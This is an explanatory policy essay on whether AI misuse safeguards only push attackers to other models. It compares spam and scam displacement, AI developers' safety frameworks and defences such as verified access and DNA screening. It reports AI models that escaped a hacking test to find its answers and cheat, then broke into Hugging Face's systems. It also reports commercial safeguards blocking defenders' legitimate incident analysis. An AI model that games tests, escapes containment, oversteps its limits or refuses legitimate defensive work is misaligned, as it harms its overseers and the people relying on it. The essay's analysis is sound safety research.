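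Social media provides a clearer example of a change of audience. In June 2024 Singapore required several companies, including Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to take measures against scams. In 2025 reported scams that began on Facebook fell by about 40% and those on Instagram by about 45%, while those on TikTok, which the requirements did not cover, rose by 38%. The police's percentages imply that TikTok gained about 750 cases while the two Meta services lost more than 4,000. Some scams may have moved to TikTok, but even if all its extra cases came from Meta's services, they would account for less than a fifth of the fall there.

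Scams on messaging platforms also fell by 38%, and all reported scams fell by 28%, to 37,308. Singapore was doing many other things to prevent scams, so the decline can't all be due to the rules for online services. The average loss per case rose by about 13%, perhaps because the remaining criminals chose more profitable scams. But total losses fell too, so most of the abuse that left the defended services did not reappear elsewhere in the police's figures.

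Singapore has since extended its rules. According to Business Today's *Whatsapp, Telegram Face New Anti-Scam Rule In Singapore* (2026), a code now covers seven messaging services, including iMessage and Google's messaging app, and separate requirements apply to TikTok.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

A spammer who switched from .cn to .ru still had to get past the recipient's spam filter. An attacker who switches from a guarded model to an open-weight one, as some of the attackers described earlier may have done, avoids all of the first developer's safeguards and may face none on the new model. The closest equivalent of a spam filter is the victim's own security, which works whichever model the attacker used. In the FortiGate campaign, for example, the attacker repeatedly failed against systems whose owners had installed updates.

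A link to a .ru site worked as well as a link to a .cn site, so CNNIC could not weaken spammers by refusing to sell them domains. An attacker who switches AI models, however, may lose capability. In July 2026, switching from the best closed model to Kimi K3 would have made an attacker much less able to produce a complete exploit for Chrome. The spammers' move to .ru is therefore a good guide to what happens when a developer blocks an easy task, but it would lead one to underestimate the value of blocking a task that the substitutes do poorly.

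The banks are a better comparison for hard tasks. They met both conditions for guarding a hard step, since sellers had few good substitutes and investigators could recognise the step. A payment for pills looks much like any other pharmacy sale, so investigators could connect it to a spam campaign only by buying something themselves. They can do something similar with shops that resell AI access, as ThreatDown did when it traced which companies' models those shops were using. But an attacker who combines models in private sells nothing, so investigators can't use a test purchase to connect the harmless requests to the attack.

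The amount of abuse a defender has to stop also differs. Spammers sent enormous numbers of emails for each sale, so a 70% cut in spam did a lot of good. A similar cut would also help against propaganda campaigns and mass fraud with AI, but for some other kinds of misuse a single success would be a disaster. Suppose that 100 attackers each have an independent 5% chance of succeeding. On average five succeed, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If a safeguard stops 70 of them, the average falls to 1.5, but the chance of at least one success is still about 79%.

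The result is less discouraging when each attacker is very unlikely to succeed. If each has a 0.1% chance, stopping 70 out of 100 lowers the chance of any success from about 10% to 3%, nearly in proportion to the cut in attackers. A safeguard that many attackers evade can therefore still prevent much of the risk of a rare catastrophe, unless it stops only the least capable attackers. It probably stops more of those, because skilled and well-funded attackers can switch to substitutes more easily.

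Defenders of email could also act against suppliers that spammers were already using. They could disconnect a host, and eNom could suspend a domain name after selling it. But nobody can withdraw a model's weights from people who have downloaded them. The nearest equivalent in spam was the stockpiled .cn names, which kept working after the rule changed. Spammers used up those names in six weeks, whereas downloaded weights can be reused indefinitely.

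Attackers who use a hosted service can still lose their accounts, as the one Unit 42 studied could have. The largest open-weight models need data-centre chips, so a company that rents out those chips could also refuse a customer it knew to be an attacker. But the history of spam hosting suggests that the attacker would soon find another supplier, unless suppliers had as much to lose as the banks did.

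### Lessons that still apply

A supplier cannot judge its success by how much abuse it sees on its own service. CNNIC could truthfully have announced that spammers had almost abandoned .cn, even though people were receiving as much spam as before. Similarly, an AI company that finds little misuse of its best-guarded model knows that attackers aren't using that model much, but not whether they are doing less harm. Counting successful attacks would be the equivalent of counting the spam people receive. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, but they wouldn't need to know that to see whether the total had fallen.

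Displacement can also be expensive or incomplete. Spammers replaced their .cn names at little cost, but pharmacies paid heavily to change banks, and most of the scams that disappeared from Facebook and Instagram did not turn up on TikTok. A few documented cases of attackers switching models therefore do not show that refusals have no effect.

Even a temporary disruption can be worthwhile, and with AI the benefits may last longer than they did with spam. After the shutdown of McColo, a web host that spammers relied on, spammers returned to the same inboxes and sent as much as before. If losing access to a model delays attackers, companies can repair software flaws in the meantime, and those flaws stay repaired when the attackers find another model.

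A restriction works better when it also covers the alternatives. Liu and colleagues thought that raising the minimum price of domain names worldwide would probably hold spammers back, though honest buyers would also have to pay more. Raising the price at one registry was unlikely to have much effect, because spammers would buy from another.

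## How developers respond when other models are less guarded

An AI company can't make its competitors adopt its safeguards, so it has to decide what to do when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. Several companies have set out their answers in safety frameworks, mostly voluntary documents that list the abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the latest rewrite of that framework, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks are evidence of how far developers accept the argument that a safeguard is pointless if another model will provide the help it blocks.

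### OpenAI's three conditions

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI promises not to release either kind of model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

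A section on marginal risk lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another leading developer has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

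OpenAI's promise to stay more protective is easy to keep when the rival model is open-weight. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards, so almost any working filter is more protective. The main constraint is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

To decide correctly, OpenAI would have to consider attackers who combine models. In the four-step example earlier, the improved unguarded model succeeded at the hardest step half the time, nearly as often as the frontier model. If the frontier model stopped refusing that step, an attacker using both models would succeed 51% of the time instead of 43%. A company that compared the two models separately might miss this increase.

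Competitors' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework does not apply the clause's three conditions to this assessment. In principle, a careless competitor could therefore reduce the protection that OpenAI considers sufficient, without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

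In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The changes described there concerned monitoring, training and security, with no mention of competitors. In late September, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

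OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from the clause that summer with its strongest model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could build working exploits and was easy to misuse. OpenAI might have cited GLM-5.3 as a reason to relax its safeguards on abilities that both models had, but not on Astra's more advanced abilities, which GLM-5.3 lacked.

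### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, has no equivalent clause. Anthropic instead reduced the commitments it makes regardless of what competitors do. Earlier versions tied its safeguards to the absolute risk from its own models. Since a rewrite on 24 February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to improve safety while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

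Anthropic's own plans still include important safeguards against misuse. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. A competitor's unguarded model doesn't release it from that commitment. The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is wider for more capable models. For those, it recommends that even well-funded groups should be unlikely to get past a company's safeguards reliably, but it does not guarantee this for its own.

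Anthropic may also argue that a model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If it relies partly on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must agree to the decision, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

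Careful competitors can raise Anthropic's standards. If every competitor whose models can automate AI research can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its own models until it can. If Anthropic has a clear lead in such models, it promises to delay as needed until it can make that case itself. It admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

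Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In April it added that it might pause even outside these situations, and gave the trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it promised to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a report. None of these amendments lets it drop a safeguard because a competitor has done so. GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow, but said the overall effect would depend partly on how other companies reacted.

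Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### When a safeguard costs more than it prevents

The case for such clauses is that a safeguard can burden honest users even when it prevents no harm. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests a month, 9,950 from honest users and 50 from attackers who make one request each. If all 50 attackers do the same work just as well with an open-weight model the same day, the filter has blocked 9,950 honest requests without preventing any harm. It may also have pushed some honest customers to a company with weaker monitoring.

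If 20 of the 50 attackers give up, the filter turns away about 500 honest requests for every attacker it stops. That many refusals would be excessive for preventing a few spam emails but easily justified if they prevented an epidemic.

A company that wants to relax a safeguard therefore needs to know how many attackers would switch, and how much worse they would do with the substitute. OpenAI can download and test a competitor's model to confirm that it is unguarded, but it can't measure switching this way because attackers who switch leave its service. The clause depends on an estimate that can't yet be made from case reports or samples of attackers.

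### Five small increases

The main objection is that companies that measure themselves against the least careful competitor can lower the standard step by step. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack in a year is 1%, and five companies each release a model under the same rule, that a release may add at most two percentage points to the risk that existed the day before.

| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase since the day before | Increase since the start |
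|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

All five companies obey the rule, yet the risk becomes 11 times as high. The rule would have stopped any one company from adding ten points at once, but it fails here because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

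Safeguards can weaken in the same way. One company drops a filter because a competitor's model already does what the filter blocks, and a third company then cites them both to justify dropping its own. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the competitor, which prevents it from becoming the least careful company. But every company except the least careful one could still weaken its safeguards most of the way to that company's level, and a new company with even weaker safeguards would let them all go further.

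Developers of open-weight models and developers of closed models can also treat each other's releases as a baseline of risk that already exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) is joint guidance from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. A closed developer can argue that open-weight models have already made a dangerous ability available.

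Comparing an open-weight model with the best closed models can also understate the open-weight model's risk. If the closed models' safeguards work, most attackers can't use those models' full abilities. An open-weight model that only matches them could then add a good deal of risk, because it gives those abilities to everyone. Tse and colleagues reduce this problem by recommending that developers test what an attacker could get from a model after altering it, and set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also warn that small increases can compound over successive releases, and want developers to review periodically whether the release threshold should change.

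### Ways to stop the slide

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely partly on disclosure. OpenAI has to announce any adjustment it makes under its clause. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. In the example, such reports would have shown the yearly risk climbing from 1% to 11%, even though each company could truthfully call its own contribution small. But customers and governments can't act on a report unless they have some way to put pressure on the company. They may also be unable to check the comparison, since companies keep many details of their safeguards secret so that attackers can't exploit them.

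A fixed baseline would prevent developers from using each release to justify the next. Suppose the five companies agreed never to raise the risk more than five percentage points above the original 1%. The first two releases would pass, but the third would fail because it would bring the total increase to six points.

Parts of the existing frameworks compare a model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines one of its thresholds for new biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore doesn't make either threshold harder to reach. However, OpenAI's baseline determines only whether a model needs safeguards, and OpenAI's clause on competitors can still change how strong those safeguards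 have to be.

Fixed baselines become harder to use over time. To compare a new model with the tools of 2021, a researcher has to find volunteers who can work without newer AI, which is now built into search engines. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are often difficult to establish. A fixed limit can also seem unfair. The third company in the example has to hold back its model because of risks the first two created, even if its safeguards are the best of the three. If a fourth company ignores the limit, the third company's restraint may achieve little.

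Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve some decisions, which gives people outside its management a chance to object, but they would face the same competitors and could reach the same conclusion as the executives. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. If countries do this through national regulation, it wants them to harmonise their standards. Such oversight would address the incentive to copy the least careful company, at least among the companies it covered, but it would not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

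### When safeguards stop the defenders

Safeguards can also obstruct people who are trying to stop an attack. The best first-hand account is *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. It describes an automated break-in that spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, then stole login details to reach others.

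Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. It complained that no usage policy bound the attacker, while its own investigators were locked out. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test of their hacking ability. CSIS reports that the models were looking for the test's solutions so they could cheat. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company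 could test their full abilities.

The attacking models were therefore less guarded than the ones Hugging Face tried to use, as it had suspected. But no criminal had chosen them to avoid another company's refusals, so the incident is not evidence that attackers switch models. It is good evidence for the other half of the complaint, that a filter given only attack commands can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

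The disclosure doesn't establish how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a very large model, which many hospitals and small businesses lack. It also has an interest in promoting open-weight models, since it hosts them, although it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial ones. It advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. SANS, which trains security professionals, has repeated that advice.

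### Verified access for security professionals

Developers mainly respond by loosening safeguards for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Under Anthropic's policy, trusted users are exempt from some classifiers. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

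Verification gives the developer information that the request lacks. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a monitor had to block far fewer honest requests when it could recognise returning users, which suggests that verification could help a great deal. There is also some evidence that selected defenders put strong models to good use. Mozilla fixed about 14 months' worth of security bugs in one month after it gained access to Mythos Preview.

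Neither result measures how well verification works. In its account of Astra, OpenAI did not report how many defenders had applied, how long they waited, how often it turned away a genuine one or how many attackers had obtained access. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

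A company under attack can't wait long for approval. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so a week-long verification process would have been useless unless the company had applied beforehand. Even immediate approval would not have kept the stolen passwords in Hugging Face's logs on its own computers, which was the second benefit the company found in GLM-5.2.

Verified accounts are also attractive targets for theft. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits from known flaws, but that score reflects the abilities available through Daybreak Blue, not through an ordinary account. An attacker who took over a verified account could therefore get help with the steps that the safeguards normally block. Criminals have already advertised what they claim are security teams' accounts on older models. The developer can at least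 close a stolen account and contact its verified owner once it notices the theft.

### Defences that work whichever model attackers use

Some defences don't require anyone to know which model an attacker used. Each protects a different step, and the evidence for them is uneven.

When companies share information about attackers, attackers find it harder to move to a new service unrecognised. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the victim had the complete log of the attack but could not identify the model, while OpenAI could link the attack to its own test. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's full report on the incident, according to Fortune (2026). In earlier cases, shared information helped OpenAI recognise the people behind an influence operation and helped Unit 42 learn about a banned account.

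These cases don't show how many attacks sharing information prevents. Sharing also works poorly against someone who runs an open-weight model privately, because no provider has a record to share. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could study abuse of similar hosted models to learn what people might be doing with downloaded ones. They accept that this would not let a developer see how people use its own downloaded model.

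Repairing software helps stop attackers from breaking in. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its handling of datasets that had let the intruders run their code. This should stop anyone from getting in the same way, whether they use Astra, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. The FortiGate attacker repeatedly failed against updated systems, which is direct evidence that such repairs can stop an attacker who has AI help.

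AI can also speed up the repairs. CSIS reports that automated systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11. But patches don't stop attackers who log in with stolen passwords, and defenders can't patch flaws they haven't found. OpenAI's models used such a flaw to get out of their test environment. CSIS points to GOLD EAGLE, a new American clearinghouse that coordinates the discovery and repair of flaws with AI, as a model for biology and nuclear security, but reports no results from it yet.

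Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence could be dangerous. They do this before a design on a computer is made into physical material, so screening could stop someone who got the design from an unguarded model, a combination of models or a textbook.

Recent research suggests that even experts with specialised AI still need this step. CSIS describes an August 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had to synthesise and test nearly 300 to get 16 that worked. Someone trying to develop a harmful virus this way would probably also need many sequences, which would give a screening company many chances to notice.

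The study doesn't show that screening catches attackers, because the researchers had a legitimate purpose and were not trying to evade anyone. A check that compares orders with known dangerous sequences might also miss a new design that works like one of them. An attacker refused by one DNA company could try another that doesn't screen, or use a laboratory that can make its own DNA. CSIS recommends extending the American screening framework to public and private laboratories, but the government has not finished an update that was due in August 2025.
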